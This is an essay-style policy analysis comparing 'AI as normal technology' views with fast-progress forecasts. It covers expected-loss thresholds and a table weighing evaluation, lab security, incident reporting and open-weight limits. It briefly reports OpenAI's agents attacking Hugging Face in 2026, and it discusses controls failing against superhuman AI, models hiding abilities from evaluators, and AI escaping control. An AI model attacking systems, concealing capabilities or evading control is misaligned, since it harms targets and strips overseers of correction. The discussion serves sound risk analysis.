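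Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent comes from cybersecurity. Automatic tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years. Anyone can download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders have better access to the systems being tested. The two researchers admit that earlier changes were painful and that teenagers could for a time bring down major websites. The precedent is also weaker for AI that can plan and carry out an attack itself, because these tools only find flaws, and a person still has to exploit them.

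The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a more recent example. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. Frustrated by this, Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations formed an alliance to share open security tools. The case supports the concern about defenders' access, but it also shows that a company's AI can cause trouble elsewhere before the company regains control of it.

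Kapoor and Narayanan object to some limits more than others. They consider American chip export controls a modest measure, and they think voluntary evaluations before release could help if they gave defenders more time to prepare. They ask supporters of stronger intervention to say where it would stop, because the government might otherwise demand new powers with each advance in AI.

### The reply from people who expect fast progress

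If AI becomes superhuman within a few years, defences in hospitals and power companies may not keep up. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's argument about failing controls applies here, because a defence that stops a human attacker with an AI tool may not stop an AI that is better than any human at getting around it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups and describe three as "no regret". The fourth group includes open model releases and wide access to AI for defence. They accept that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

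This is a weak point in their position, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Being ready to change course therefore protects only against later releases. They also advise policymakers to prefer measures that would at least do no harm if their main assumptions proved wrong. Banning open weights would do harm if progress is slow, as would openly releasing the most capable models if progress is fast, so neither policy meets that standard.

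Some people who expect AI to be extraordinary still agree with the two researchers about policy. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, rejects their comparison with past inventions but says their conclusions may be right for the opposite reason, because slowing the development of defences is especially dangerous if AI gives attackers extraordinary new abilities.

The two camps therefore disagree about losses as well as probabilities. With only the fast and slow branches, strict limits have a lower expected loss than assurance when the chance of fast progress is above 62.5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that limits would do further harm in the slow branch. If this harm were 20 units, the threshold would rise to 75 per cent. Someone who thinks the loss table understates how much limits help against superhuman AI might raise the advantage of limits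 over assurance in the fast branch from 15 to 45. That change alone would lower the original threshold to 36 per cent. With both changes, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Two people who each put the chance of fast progress at 60 per cent could still choose differently because they assign different losses.

### Four measures compared

The next table compares four measures when progress is fast and when it is slow. Its entries are mostly arguments rather than measurements.

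| Measure | Benefit if fast | Benefit if slow | Cost | Where it could do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | May reveal dangerous abilities before release | Finds ordinary faults and security flaws | From about $300,000 for a limited audit; much more if it delays a release | Fast: false confidence after a clean result. Slow: false alarms that delay useful products |
| Laboratory security | Makes it harder to steal or sabotage a dangerous model | Protects trade secrets and customers | No reliable figure; strict rules also slow research | Slow: lost research, and a backlash against security |
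| Incident reporting | Warns others after early failures | Shows how people misuse AI in practice | Staff time and legal risk; no reliable total | Either: published details could help attackers |
| Limits on open weights or development | Buys time and keeps dangerous abilities from more people | Little or none | Lost products and research, with no known maximum | Slow: concentrated power and weaker defences. Fast: defenders may lack tools, or development may move abroad |

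**Independent evaluation** has strong support partly because the term covers very different policies. The joint essay proposes that auditors test AI regularly during training and again at the end of it. Clark supports a network of outside evaluators, but he lists mandatory testing before release among the actions that people would regret if short forecasts proved wrong. He expects it to slow development and provoke a backlash like the one against California's SB 1047. Such a law would apply to his own company, so he has a stake in the question as well as experience of the burdens. People with opposed forecasts agree that someone should collect the evidence, but not on whether an evaluator should be able to stop a release. The most important unknown is how much harm evaluation prevents, particularly if a model can hide its abilities.

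The case for **laboratory security** also depends on how strict the security is. Clark includes more investment in security among his "no regret" actions, but warns that extreme measures could make work at AI companies very unpleasant and slow down research. Companies might then relax security after a few years, possibly just before they needed it. He does not estimate what either version would cost or how many thefts it would prevent. Very strict secrecy could also weaken independent evaluation, another widely supported measure, by keeping evaluators out.

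**Incident reporting** could fill a gap in both camps' evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor identify in *AI as Normal Technology*: researchers know very little about how attackers use AI. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies on news coverage, so it misses incidents that journalists never hear about or choose not to report.

Companies sometimes have much better records. Clark reports that Google's security staff catalogued 12,000 real attempts, from more than 20 countries, to use AI in cyberattacks. Google DeepMind identified seven typical kinds of attack in these records and built 50 test problems from them, of which an experimental Gemini model solved 12. Mandatory reporting could give outside evaluators similar material. Its value is less certain if AI capability advances quickly, because a report comes too late when the first serious incident is irreversible. A company might also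 look less carefully for incidents if it had to disclose every one it found, and nobody knows how large either problem would be.

**Limits on open weights or development** are the only measure in the table that one camp thinks may be necessary and the other expects to make society less safe. Limits on development are also difficult because a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog, one participant said that any plan that works only if a major actor goes against its own incentives has a weakness, though not a decisive one.

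The effect of a temporary limit on open weights depends heavily on whether defenders can use the model in the meantime. Suppose defenders need 12 months with a new model to fix the flaws it can find. If everyone receives the model at once, attackers have 12 months to exploit those flaws. If defenders get it four months before attackers do, attackers have only eight months. If the limit keeps defenders out too, attackers still have 12 months, but starting later. If the limit makes governments complacent, so that the fixes take 18 months, attackers have 14 months even when defenders get the four-month head start, which is worse than no limit.

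Both camps might accept a short delay that gives many defenders early access, at least for cyberattacks. Researchers could test part of the argument by recording how long hospitals and power companies take to fix flaws after a new model finds them. Someone who fears that AI could escape human control would find this data less reassuring, because a single failure during the eight months might cause a catastrophe.
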